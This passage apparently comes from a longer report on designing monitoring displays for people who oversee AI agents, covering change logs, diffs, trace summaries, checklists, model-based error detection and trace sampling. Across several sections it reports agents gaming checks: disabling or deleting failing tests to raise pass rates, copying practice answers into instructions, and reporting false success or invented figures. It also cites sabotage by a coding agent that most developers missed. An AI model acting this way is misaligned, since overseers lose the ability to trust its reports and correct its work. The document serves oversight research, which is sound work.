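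They recommend putting the most important changes at the top of the table, which is sensible but may not be enough. In an earlier study, *Supporting change detection in complex dynamic situations* (2012), Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues reduced the information the table added, but the table still didn't help people who had other tasks.

*Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment* (Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues, 2015) used the same simulation to study interruptions. After 24 seconds away, students with the table took 2.57 seconds to resume work, compared with 2.15 seconds for those without it, and they reported a higher mental load. But no aircraft turned hostile during the interruption, so the table had no important changes to show, and the experiment could measure its drawbacks but not its benefits. A delay of 0.4 seconds would hardly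 matter to someone overseeing an agent.

An overseer catching up on a run is much like the students in the second experiment by Vallières and colleagues. One who keeps a log open while writing code or answering another agent is more like the students in the first, and the log could make both jobs harder. But overseers can usually pause the agent while they read, which the students could not do.

Researchers disagree about what to show when someone returns from an interruption. Hodgetts and colleagues suggest removing the tool just after the interruption, when people are busiest, and bringing it back gradually. But in St. John and Smallman's experiment on supervising missions, it worked better to show new messages on the map immediately and hide older ones until people asked for them. Their approach seems better for a paused agent, because nothing else is happening in the run. The display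 could open the log when the overseer returns, offer to pause the agent, and show only the number of unread changes the rest of the time.

### What a log for a run should record

Tam and Greenberg (2006), in *A framework for asynchronous change awareness in collaborative documents and workspaces*, studied what people need to know when others have worked on a shared document in their absence. People first need to know whether anything has changed, which a count of unread changes can show. They may then want to know who changed what, where, when, how and why.

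One example is a housing development in the Canadian town of Canmore. The developers and the town's planning office sent versions of the plan back and forth, and in one version the developers added a gate across the main entrance. It was a small mark on a complicated drawing, and the office approved the plan without noticing it. The council said it would not have approved the gate had it known, but by then the gate was in place. An automatic comparison of the two versions could have listed the gate, but someone might still have overlooked it among the many other changes.

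An agent can make a similarly small change with large consequences, for example by adding one line to a settings file that gives a program access to customer records. A log for a run should cover at least five areas:

| Area | Always log | Log above a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Deletions, and edits outside the folders the task concerns | Large rewrites |
| Permissions | New access to files, networks, accounts or passwords, and any approval step that someone turns off | |
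| Plan | Steps added or dropped, and targets lowered | Delays |
| Spending | Increases in the budget | Each further quarter of the budget, and lasting jumps in the rate |
| Tests | Tests deleted, disabled or rewritten | Tests that used to pass and now fail repeatedly |

Suppose the overseer of the agent with 50 tests to fix leaves at 10:00 and returns at 10:30. The log might look like this:

| Time | Area | Change |
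|---|---|---|
| 10:07 | Tests | Agent disabled the refund test |
| 10:19 | Tests | Agent enabled the refund test again |
| 10:25 | Spending | 20,000 tokens per minute over the last five minutes, up from 5,000 |
| 10:26 | Spending | Passed 40% of the budget |
| 10:28 | Plan | Agent lowered the target for 10:30 from 45 passing tests to 41 |

Comparing the snapshots from 10:00 and 10:30 would miss the twelve minutes without the refund test. The overseer can follow the links in the first two rows to see what the agent did in between. The change in the fourth row should probably be left out, because nobody would act on it.

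The display should detect these changes from the files, the permission settings and the billing records, not from the agent's own report.

Designers also have to define when the overseer "last looked". The time they last had the window open is a poor guide, since people can look straight at a change without registering it. It is safer to keep a row marked as new until the overseer dismisses it. The linked table in the experiment by St. John and colleagues similarly turned a row grey only when the participant had reported the change. Overseers have to click once per row, and some will dismiss everything without reading it, but the display won't hide changes they never opened.

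### Deciding which changes are significant

In the table that Vallières and colleagues tested, only about one change in four mattered. A designer can raise that share by asking overseers which changes they would act on. Smallman and St. John give the example of a user who says, "I only care when aircraft altitude drops below 10,000 feet". St. John and Smallman call simple rules like this trip wires, and argue that even crude ones free people to look for subtler problems.

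The students who supervised drones relied on the timeline's icons for threats and targets, both of which affected their mission. They used the icons for the drones' status only to fill in a report for the researchers, and several found the timeline cluttered. Scott and colleagues therefore recommend that a log include only events that bear on the user's goals and possible actions.

Designers can use old traces to compare logging rules before anyone uses the log. Suppose overseers review 20 finished runs and mark 30 changes they would have wanted to know about. A rule that logs every edited file produces 60 rows per run and catches 28 of the 30. A rule that logs only edits to tests and edits outside the task's folders produces five rows per run and catches 24. At three seconds per row, the first log takes three minutes per run to read and the second takes 15 seconds. The second rule is probably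 better, unless one of the four extra changes it misses is serious. In that case, the designer can add a rule for that kind of change.

Thresholds for numbers have to allow for noise. In the earlier example of a large codebase, the difference between two counts of failing tests had a standard deviation of 7.1, so a threshold of 5 would log a change in almost half of all comparisons even if the agent did nothing. A threshold of 20 would do so in about one comparison in 200, but it would miss an agent that broke ten tests. Averaging several readings before comparing them allows a lower threshold but adds some delay.

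The result also depends on which earlier value the display uses for comparison. Suppose the threshold is 20 failures and the agent breaks one test per minute. If the display compares each reading with the one before, the rise will probably never trigger the log by itself. If it compares each reading with the last value it logged, it will add a row after about 20 minutes. A value that hovers around a fixed limit produces too many rows, one at every crossing. The designer can prevent this with two limits, for example by logging a problem when failures rise above 30 and a recovery only when they fall below 20.

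Any rule for choosing which changes to show will sometimes hide one that matters. Vallières and colleagues warn that people may trust automatic ranking too much or stop trusting it. A line at the bottom of the log, such as "37 smaller changes not shown", would remind the overseer that the list is a selection and let them open the rest.

### Diffs and AgentStepper

Most overseers of code already have a kind of change log, the diff, which needs no threshold because it shows every difference. Tam and Greenberg mention one program, Flexible Diff, that can mute small differences in text. Muting them would be risky in code, where changing "<" to "<=" can decide whether a customer gets a refund.

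An ordinary diff compares only the beginning and end of a run. Hutter and Pradel (2026) describe a tool, AgentStepper, that also records the steps in between. It uses git, a program that stores successive versions of files, called commits. AgentStepper makes a commit whenever a tool call has changed the files, and a language model writes a short message describing the change. The commits appear in a list beside the agent's conversation, and links in the conversation lead to the matching diffs.

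In a test of the tool, twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates studied finished runs. Half used AgentStepper, and the others read the raw logs in a code editor. In two tasks, they had 12 minutes to find a bug in the program that ran the agent. In a third, they answered 14 questions about what an agent had done.

| | Raw logs | AgentStepper |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs found | 2 of 12 attempts (17%) | 6 of 10 attempts (60%) |
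| Score on the questions | 64% | 67% |
| Frustration, out of 7 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

In one of the bug tasks, the agent's editing tool reported success, but the edit never reached the file. The raw log contained the success message, while the list of commits showed that the code hadn't changed. This is a good reason to detect changes independently of the agent.

The study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the diffs, because AgentStepper also arranges the log as a conversation and summarizes each step in a sentence. In the other bug task, the agent failed because it couldn't connect to a running container, which a diff of the code wouldn't obviously reveal. Yet in both tasks, three of five people found the bug with AgentStepper and one of six found it with the raw logs. Hutter and Pradel report that these differences are statistically significant, but Fisher's exact test, which is suited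 to such small groups, gives p = 0.24 for each task. The participants were also looking for faults in the agent's own program, while an overseer usually has to decide whether to accept the agent's work.

### Code that is wrong without having changed

Suppose an online shop has a function that returns a price in dollars, and four other parts of the program use it. An agent changes the function to return cents, so a price of 12.50 becomes 1250. The agent updates three of the four parts but overlooks the one that prints invoices, which now bills the customer $1,250. The diff shows the new function and the three updates, but not the invoice code, because the agent didn't change it.

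Highlighting changes can make this kind of fault harder to find. Tam and Greenberg show a program diagram with the changed parts in bold and the rest faded, which makes the changes much easier to spot. In the shop example, the same technique would fade the faulty code because that code hasn't changed.

A display can search for everything that uses a changed function. "Price function: used in 4 places, 3 changed, 1 unchanged" would lead the overseer to the invoice code, the one place left unchanged. The search won't find every use, since another company's software may depend on the function. Tests can catch the fault if they cover the invoices and the agent hasn't changed the amount the tests expect.

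A diff also omits work that the agent should have done and didn't. If the request was to correct prices on the website and in the app, and the agent didn't update the app, the diff will contain only good changes to the website. The overseer has to compare the diff with the request to notice that the app changes are missing.

Some actions don't alter the project's files. If an agent sends an email, deletes rows from a database or reads a file of passwords, the diff won't show it. The change log has to get these events from the record of tool calls or from the systems the agent used.

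## Condensing an agent's trace for review

Many agents don't edit files. An agent that compares ticket prices on several websites leaves no file changes to show in a diff, only a long trace of pages it opened, buttons it clicked and reasons it gave. A display can still condense this trace by summarizing the steps, drawing them on a timeline, labeling the run "waiting" or "finished", or listing the requirements that the result meets. Unlike a delta or a rate, most of these forms depend on a judgement about what happened.

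Three research projects tested such displays on people in 2026. The results depended on whether participants had to look up a fact, notice that an agent needed them, or decide whether its answer was right.

### Errors in an ordinary trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a program in which an agent operates a web browser while a person supervises. Its trace shows the plan, a description of each action, a summary of each group of actions, and screenshots, with the final answer at the end.

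In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. The agent had to put a pizza in a restaurant's online shopping cart, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Although participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again, the result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts at the pizza order, five of ten at the recipe list, and ten of twelve at the aquarium question.

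In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items. The participant believed this, but the cart held only two. A display that counted the items in the cart would have exposed the error.

The aquarium errors were harder to see. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for children and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Only two participants caught this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

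Participants found the trace long and repetitive, especially when they came back to it after doing something else. Some had doubts but didn't follow them up. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Three asked for a clearer view of what had changed when the agent revised its plan, a delta a display could easily compute.

### Three summaries of the same kind of run

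For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays. Participants looked at finished runs and decided whether the agent's answer was correct. They could also say they didn't have enough information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks.

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation summary explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
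- The specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. Below them it listed the agent's assumptions, such as that a museum visitor would bring no guests.

The original trace was always available beside the summary.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
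| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best but also took longest. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. The gap between the flowchart and the specification could be due to chance (p = 0.14 by Fisher's exact test, which treats every judgement as independent). Each summary also had its own tasks, so the specification's may have been easier.

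The participants' explanations are more informative than the percentages. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent had approached the task sensibly. One believed the result because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical."

This reasoning fails because a summary of the steps mostly describes the plan, while the error is often in how the agent carried out one of them. A flowchart for the aquarium question might list the steps "find pass prices, find ticket prices, multiply by four, subtract". It would look the same whether the agent had read the child's ticket price on the website or made it up, so a person who checks the flowchart would correctly confirm the method but couldn't detect a made-up price.

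But hiding the process caused problems too. Participants also used the process to find real errors, such as the agent never having read a review it needed. People with the specification turned to the original trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation summary. One said the context felt "very torn apart".

Another advantage of the specification, according to one participant, was that no other summary showed what the agent had been unable to find. A list of actions tends to leave this out, because a price the agent never found doesn't appear as a step. Participants also wanted to know which sources the agent hadn't tried and where it had chosen between several reasonable options.

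### A checklist linked to the trace

The third study tested an improved specification with 12 new participants. Each requirement now had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking a requirement highlighted the matching text and screenshot in the trace. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, and half the answers in each set were wrong.

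Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the usual spread between individual results:

*g* = (average with new display − average with old display) / standard deviation × a small-sample correction

When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 271 seconds on average with the ordinary trace and 230 with the new interface. Dividing the 41-second difference by the standard deviation of individual times, about 62 seconds, gives an effect size of 0.67, which the correction reduces to 0.65. The effect has a minus sign because the time went down. If the times follow bell curves, a randomly chosen search with the new interface would be faster than one with the ordinary trace about two times in three. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

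| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Time when the participant found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when the participant missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

These are rough estimates. The 95 percent confidence interval for the time to find an error includes zero, and the interval for confidence barely excludes it (0.01 to 1.88).

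Accuracy rose slightly with the new interface because participants rejected none of the correct answers, compared with two with the ordinary trace. The reported averages imply that they caught the same number of wrong answers, 13 of 24, with each display.

The change in confidence matters because it can make errors harder to catch. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted an answer were less confident when it was wrong (3.6) than when it was right (5.0). With the new interface, their confidence was almost the same (4.8 when wrong, 4.7 when right). A team that asked for a second opinion on every hesitant approval would catch some errors with the ordinary trace, but hesitation would be of little use for finding them with the new interface.

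The ticks probably contributed to this. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed in its trace to have met a requirement, that requirement got a green tick. One participant said the display seemed completely confident. People also tended to check whatever was easy, such as the arithmetic, and miss an error elsewhere.

The study may underestimate the checklist's effect. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, where a checklist might help them more or might replace the little checking they do.

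### Looking up facts about a run

A different kind of test gave a more favourable result. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) built an interface that shows the same run in several forms, including a feed of actions, a timeline of how long each activity took, a list of files and a record of terminal commands. Eight people answered questions about one run using this interface and about another using an existing program, Hermes Dashboard. The runs lasted between 19 and 40 minutes.

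Participants took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI, compared with 145 with the older program, and their accuracy rose from 80 to 93 percent. They also rated the work as less demanding and less frustrating. A single score of 50 percent with the older program accounts for part of the gain in accuracy.

Both programs contained the same kinds of information, so the benefit came from how AgentGUI arranged it. This was clearest for questions about time, where Hermes Dashboard users had to work out durations from message timestamps, while AgentGUI showed them on a chart. Participants answered these questions an average of 59 seconds faster with AgentGUI. The reported p-value of 0.008 is the lowest the test can produce with eight people, which means that all eight were faster. The gain for questions about output files was similar, at 74 seconds.

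The quiz questions were about facts of the run, such as how the agent had spent its time or which files it had produced. They had definite answers in the record, and the quiz included directions for finding them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked whether the agent's answer was right, which the record may not show.

One run in the AgentGUI study illustrates the difference. The agent had to write instructions to help a language model answer medical questions. It copied the answers to the practice questions into the instructions, which the task prohibited. With these instructions, the model scored 100 percent on the practice questions and 42 percent on the real test. Someone could correctly report how long the agent had worked and which files it had written without realising it had cheated.

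An overseer also has to come up with the questions. AgentGUI would have helped someone who already suspected cheating find the relevant file quickly, but the study didn't test whether it would make anyone suspicious.

### Keeping several agents moving

ParallelPilot, the dashboard that Long and colleagues tested with 16 developers, condenses each run into a card with a status (such as "running", "needs attention" or "completed"), a one-line summary and a list of the files the agent has touched. A longer summary and the raw record are available from the card.

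The 63 percent increase in throughput was measured on tasks with six tickets and a 20-minute limit. Developers completed 0.445 tickets per minute with ParallelPilot and 0.272 without it. Fourteen of the 16 finished all six tickets with it, compared with eight without. Their ratings improved most on awareness. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that they noticed when agents finished or needed them rose from 3.6 to 6.2.

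The developers' sense of control rose only from 3.9 to 4.3, and their success in redirecting agents from 3.9 to 4.1. Neither change was statistically significant. When Long and colleagues asked which setup made the agents' output easier to verify, nine developers saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose their usual tools.

Some developers suspected that the dashboard made it harder to step in when an agent needed help. Without it, they had to reconstruct what each agent was doing every time they switched windows, which was tiring but kept the details fresh in their minds. One described using the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation".

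The increase in throughput can't be credited to the cards alone, because ParallelPilot also analysed the tickets before work began, warned about tasks that would change the same file, and proposed which agent should do what. Six of the eight developers who used ParallelPilot first said they applied what they had learned to the session without it, such as by asking which tasks depended on each other, which suggests that the planning mattered. The study didn't require developers to review the code. The researchers checked that each completed ticket had led to real changes, so the 63 percent measures how fast work got done, and some of that work may have been wrong.

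### Writing a checklist for a run

Across these three projects, condensed displays helped people look up facts, notice when an agent needed them, and work faster. None of the projects showed convincingly that the displays helped people catch a wrong answer or correct an agent that was going wrong. A designer can therefore use timelines and status labels with some confidence for the first three purposes, but a display for judging whether the work is right needs information that doesn't come from the agent's account.

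A checklist can provide some of it if each mark says how the display knows. Suppose the agent with 50 tests to fix says at 10:30 that it is making good progress. Its checklist could look like this:

| Requirement | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 tests pass | Not met, 41 pass | Separate run of the tests |
| All original tests are present and enabled | Met, but one was disabled for 12 minutes | Comparison of the test files, and the change log |
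| Refunds still work for orders in foreign currencies | Unknown | No test covers this |
| The old payment system is no longer in use | Assumed | Agent's statement at 10:12 |

A green tick in the fourth row would have hidden the item the overseer most needs to question. Project Progress Desk makes a similar distinction by using a lighter shade for estimated progress.

The overseer should approve the requirements before the run, so that the result can't influence them. Most assumptions become visible later, because the agent makes them when it finds something unexpected. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found the list of assumptions useful, and one suggested sorting it by importance. They also worried that a short list might be missing something. A list could be short because the agent had few choices to make or because whoever wrote the list didn't notice them.

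Someone also has to fill in the checklist for every run. The researchers did this by hand for a few tasks, but a working product would have to use a language model, which will sometimes tick off a requirement the agent didn't meet. How much this matters depends on how well models find errors in traces.

### How well models find errors in a trace

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used test of this ability. Four people with experience in software and debugging marked 841 errors in 148 traces, recording the step and kind of each error. The traces come from agents doing web research and agents repairing code. When the test came out in May 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the step and the kind of error right only 11 percent of the time.

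*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models still did badly when they had to read a whole trace at once, but did much better when they judged it one step at a time. Madvil, Dym and their colleagues work for Deepchecks, which developed the step-by-step method.

| Model and method | Web research: flagged steps that contained an error | Code repair: flagged steps that contained an error |
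|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole trace | 34% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole trace | 26% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4, step by step | 82% | 86% |

These percentages are the share of flags that were right, not the share of errors the model found. Someone who flagged steps at random would score about 29 percent, because 575 of the 1,987 steps in TRAIL contain at least one error. The models that read whole traces were much better at naming the kinds of errors in a trace than at locating them. Between 23 and 29 percent of the code repair traces were too long for them to read.

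The labels in TRAIL also have faults. In one trace, an agent repeatedly called a tool with invalid input. The annotators sometimes marked the step where the model wrote the input and sometimes the step where the tool rejected it. A model can therefore find the right error but get no credit because it marks the other step.

Judging steps separately has a weakness too. In a run where an agent had to find two measurements in a video, the step-by-step judge caught the invalid tool calls and the invented answer. It missed that the agent kept failing in the same way and never found relevant evidence, because no single step showed either problem. A second judge that looked at the whole run caught the repeated failure and the missing evidence but not the invalid calls. A display should use both judges, just as it should show a rate as well as individual events.

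The Deepchecks method also combines the verdicts into one label for the run, and by default it marks the run as failed if any step fails. If a judge wrongly fails 2 percent of good steps, a perfect run of 100 steps has an 87 percent chance of being marked as failed (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Madvil and colleagues acknowledge that a minor formatting error shouldn't count against a whole run, and they want future versions to weigh errors by severity.

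Another approach lets the model search the trace for evidence instead of reading it from start to finish. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (October 2026) describes such a system, called Sauron. On TRAIL's web research traces, Sauron with GPT-5.6 Sol beat the best simpler method tested by 18 percentage points at finding the right step, but cost two to three times as much. When Sauron could see only the state the agent left behind and not the trace, its score for finding errors fell by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving the model the full trace raised the score by only 0.01 and tripled the cost. A model, at least, therefore gains little from reading the whole trace when it can search it instead.

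Overseers often want to know the specific step where a failed run first went wrong, rather than just a list of errors. Models often fail to identify this step. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, identified it about 40 to 44 percent of the time on average, even though answers up to three steps too early counted as correct. On long coding tasks, they identified it 13 to 26 percent of the time.

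Results also look much better when researchers insert the errors themselves. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to pick out the step that caused a failure. It chose the exact step in 91 percent of failures created by inserting an error, but in only 27 percent of natural failures. Inserted errors may be easier to spot, but the two sets also differed in other ways. The natural failures had about 27 steps each instead of six, and the program had 218 of them to learn from instead of more than 6,000. Either way, a designer who reads that a product finds 90 percent of errors should check whether those errors were inserted or natural.

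Newer models will probably improve on these figures, but a correct flag helps only if the overseer acts on it. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94 percent failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56 percent accepted the malicious code.

For now, a display should point to a range of steps in the trace rather than a single step. *FALAT* (2026) describes a method that found the exact step with the error in 22 to 29 percent of failures in one set of traces, but came within five steps of it in up to 53 percent. If a display highlights only the step the method picks, the overseer will usually start reading in the wrong place, but if it also highlights the five steps on either side, the highlighted range will contain the error about half the time. Eleven steps of the median length that Zhu and colleagues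 measured contain about 2,400 tokens of agent output. Reading them takes about seven minutes, plus time for any tool results the overseer needs.

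## Keeping the raw record within reach

Highlighting the steps around a suspected error helps only if something has already flagged the run. An overseer who opens a trace only after seeing an unusual number or a warning will never read the runs that looked normal. This is the best argument for keeping raw traces in front of people, and anyone designing a display around derived quantities needs to answer it.

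### Problems that nobody thought to measure

A deviation display relies on trouble showing up as a growing gap between what people expect and what they see. In *Problem detection*, Klein, Pliske and colleagues (2004) reviewed incidents from a variety of natural settings and found that this account didn't fit them, partly because the cues could be subtle and depend on context.

Traces are full of cues like that. A line showing that an agent opened a customer's file is unremarkable if the task concerns that customer, but alarming if the task is to correct a spelling mistake on the home page. A count of files opened would be the same in both runs. A designer can write a rule for this once someone has noticed it, but the first person to notice has to be reading the trace. Researchers caught the laboratory agent that used one fruit fly to represent a whole group by reading its trace.

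Smallman and Cook, who favour derived displays, recommend that supervisors choose a few key indicators in advance and watch those. The only drawback they list is that a badly chosen set may delay detection, because it narrows what people pay attention to. This is probably a bigger problem with agents than in a refinery, because engineers have known for decades how pumps fail, while a new model may fail in ways that the previous one didn't.

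### What a calculation throws away

Even a well-chosen figure leaves things out. Suppose 40 of a project's 50 tests pass at 10:00, a pass rate of 80 percent. By 10:30 the agent has fixed one failing test and deleted five others that were failing. Now 41 of 45 tests pass, and the rate is 91 percent. With the original 50 tests it would be 82 percent, so the repair accounts for two of the 11 points and the deletions for the other nine. A graph of the pass rate would show only the 11-point rise. If the display also gave both counts, the overseer could see that one more test passes and that the total has fallen from 50 to 45.

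Averages can hide a single agent. If 99 agents write 10 files an hour each and one writes 210, the mean is

(99 × 10 + 210) / 100 = 12 files per hour

The mean would also be 12 if every agent wrote 12 files. The median, 10, hides the unusual agent. Displaying the largest value would show it, but not an agent that should have written files but wrote none. A row of dots, one for each agent, would show both and take up little more space than a number.

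Counts also omit the order of events. "One approval, one deletion" could describe an agent that got approval before deleting a database or one that got it afterwards.

Quickened displays lose information in a different way, by blending several quantities into one. Henry Birmingham and Franklin Taylor of the US Naval Research Laboratory promoted them in the 1950s for vehicles that respond slowly to their controls, such as submarines. Someone who steers a submarine by its depth alone tends to overshoot, because the boat keeps rising or sinking after the controls return to neutral. A quickened display adds speed and acceleration to the error in position and shows only the total:

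signal = error + *a* × speed + *b* × acceleration

The operator then has the much easier job of keeping one signal at zero. But suppose the boat is 30 metres too deep and rising at one metre per second, and *a* is 30 seconds. The signal is 30 − 30 = 0. This is a reasonable instruction, since the boat is already rising and needs no extra push, but the operator can't work out the boat's depth from it, because a boat resting at its target depth also produces a zero. An operator who needs to know whether there is room to pass under a ship also needs a depth gauge.

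A single "health" or "priority" score for an agent can have the same fault. If the score is the number of failing tests minus 30 times the number fixed per minute, an agent with 30 failing tests that fixes one a minute scores zero, and so does an agent that has finished. The score may be a good way to choose which agent to look at next, but it doesn't show whether the code is ready to use. The Trendicon avoids this by drawing a quantity's level and its direction of change as separate marks, though people then have more to read.

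### When the inputs are wrong

A derived quantity also reflects any faults in its inputs, as a trend line of the level gauge at Texas City would have. This worried researchers who work on ecological displays, which show the relationships a process must obey. Bijsterbosch (2015), in *Ecological Interface Design*, sets out two opposing predictions. A faulty sensor might stand out on such a display because its reading would break a relationship with the others. Or operators might mistake the displayed state for the real one because it is so easy to see.

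The evidence on noisy sensors supports the first prediction. St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, used DURESS III, another version of the simulated water plant, and gradually increased the noise in some of its sensors. At every level of noise, people with the ecological display reached their targets significantly faster than people with a different kind of display. They also controlled the plant more steadily, with fewer and shorter swings around the target.

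Noise is a fairly mild fault, however, because people can see a reading jump about. *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators* (Reising, 1999) studied sensor failures in a simulated pasteurisation plant. The experiment compared an ecological display with a conventional plant diagram that gave the measurements as numbers. It also varied whether the ecological display got its inputs from dedicated sensors or calculated them from measurements made elsewhere in the plant.

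Sensor failures didn't harm steady control with either display. When people had to work out what was wrong, the derived information seemed to help if it came from dedicated sensors, but diagnoses were less accurate if it came from distant ones. On average, neither display was better. A later journal article reported that people made the best diagnoses with the ecological display and a full set of sensors. With the bare minimum of sensors, they did slightly worse with it than with the conventional diagram, though that difference could be due to chance.

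A missing sensor can also disable a material balance check. For a water tank, the check needs a meter on the inlet, another on the outlet and a level gauge. Without the outlet meter, the display can calculate the outflow as the inflow minus the change in contents. But this calculation makes the balance zero every time, so a leak looks like water leaving through the outlet.

The same thing can happen with tests. In the example above, the number of failing tests fell from ten to four because the agent fixed one and deleted five. If the display receives only the number of failures and calculates the passes as 50 minus that number, it will report 46 passing tests when there are 41. The two counts will always add up to 50, so the check for missing tests will never find anything. A display should therefore measure both counts, even though one seems to follow from the other.

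Raw state can be wrong too. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve stuck open. Surfing Complexity's *Your lying virtual eyes* (2024) recounts that operators thought the valve was closed because its indicator light was off. The engineer Taylor Russell (2019) explains that the light reflected a command to close the valve, not the valve's actual position.

Many entries in agents' traces are claims about what happened, such as "file saved", "email sent", or a count of three items in a shopping cart that held two. If a claim is false, a link to the trace only takes the overseer to the same false claim. The overseer should therefore also be able to open the file, the sent message or the cart itself.

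### Links between a derived picture and its source

Bijsterbosch's own experiment nearly tested whether such links help. Sixteen students and researchers at Delft University of Technology supervised simulated air traffic. For any aircraft, they could open a circular diagram of the headings and speeds it could fly. Shaded wedges marked the combinations that would bring it within five nautical miles of another aircraft. The software calculated these wedges from the positions that aircraft broadcast, while the radar screen showed independently measured positions.

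In some scenarios, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its true one. This put its wedge in the wrong place and left a gap that looked safe but wasn't. The software also suggested courses, and in these scenarios three of its four suggestions were wrong. Participants had 30 seconds to accept or reject each one before it took effect automatically.

Half the participants had links between the two pictures. Pointing at an aircraft lit up its wedge, and clicking on a wedge lit up the aircraft that caused it. Comments from both groups showed that they could tell something was wrong, but participants with the links were better at identifying the faulty aircraft. Bijsterbosch found a significant difference in both simple and complex traffic, but a later analysis found one only in complex traffic (p = 0.046), where overlapping wedges are hardest to match with aircraft by eye.

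However, the links didn't significantly increase the number of wrong suggestions that people rejected. This counts less against the links because some participants accepted a suggestion just to gain manual control of the aircraft, then chose their own course. Even so, finding the cause of an error didn't reliably lead people to the right response.

The links also didn't save time. In simple traffic with a fault, participants with the links opened significantly more diagrams and took longer to respond. Only three of the eight discovered the most efficient method, clicking on the wedges nearest the suggested course to see which aircraft had caused them. Two of those three rejected most of the wrong suggestions. These numbers are tiny, but teaching overseers to trace a suspicious figure to its source would take a team very little effort.

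The error was easier to see when the aircraft was closer. It could turn a wedge by at most arcsin(7.5 / distance), which is 30 degrees for an aircraft 15 nautical miles away but less than nine degrees at 50. Similarly, a missing record of 10,000 tokens would greatly change the spending rate of a small run but barely affect that of a large one. An overseer therefore can't assume that a bad input will make a derived figure look odd.

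### Figures that an agent can influence

An agent's own report is usually weaker evidence than an independent measurement, even if most of its reports are true. Suppose half of a team's finished runs are good, and agents report success in 95 percent of the good runs and 80 percent of the bad ones. A report of success then raises the chance that a run is good from 50 percent to just 54 percent:

95 / (95 + 80) = 0.54

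If a separate set of tests passes 95 percent of good runs and 10 percent of bad ones, a pass raises the chance that the run is good to 90 percent. The important figure for each source is how often it indicates success when the work is bad.

Gosmar and colleagues built this distinction into their proposed standard for status messages, which records the source of every statement about an agent's condition. Some statements by operators or guardrails (programs that check agents' behaviour) override the agent's own account, while others appear beside it. An overseer will often learn more from seeing both, because a disagreement between the agent and an outside observer is a good reason to open the trace.

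An independently measured number can still mislead if training or instructions reward the agent for improving it. Even if a separate program had counted the 41 passing tests correctly, the pass rate would have been misleading, because deleting failing tests is a quick way to raise it. A test with new questions exposed the agent that copied practice answers into its instructions. A team can likewise keep some tests where the agent can't read or change them.

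### Reading a sample

An obvious objection to having people read traces is that there are too many. If each log takes half an hour to read, as the Magentic-One log would, a team with 1,000 runs a month would need 500 hours to read them all, which is full-time work for about three people.

But a team can learn about all its runs by reading a random selection. If a fraction *f* of the runs has a problem that a reader would recognise, the chance that a sample of *n* runs contains at least one of them is

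1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Runs read | Reading time | Chance of finding a problem that affects 10% of runs | Chance of finding one that affects 1% | If readers find nothing, the problem could still affect up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 hours | 41% | 5% | 45% of runs |
| 20 | 10 hours | 88% | 18% | 14% of runs |
| 60 | 30 hours | 99.8% | 45% | 5% of runs |

The last column gives upper limits at 95 percent confidence. Reading 20 runs a month is a good way to find common problems, but it will probably miss rare ones. A rare problem that could do serious damage needs an automatic block or an approval step instead.

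The table is also too optimistic because it assumes that readers recognise every problem they see. The people Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested caught only about half of the wrong answers, even when checking carefully. If readers do no better, the limits in the last column nearly double.

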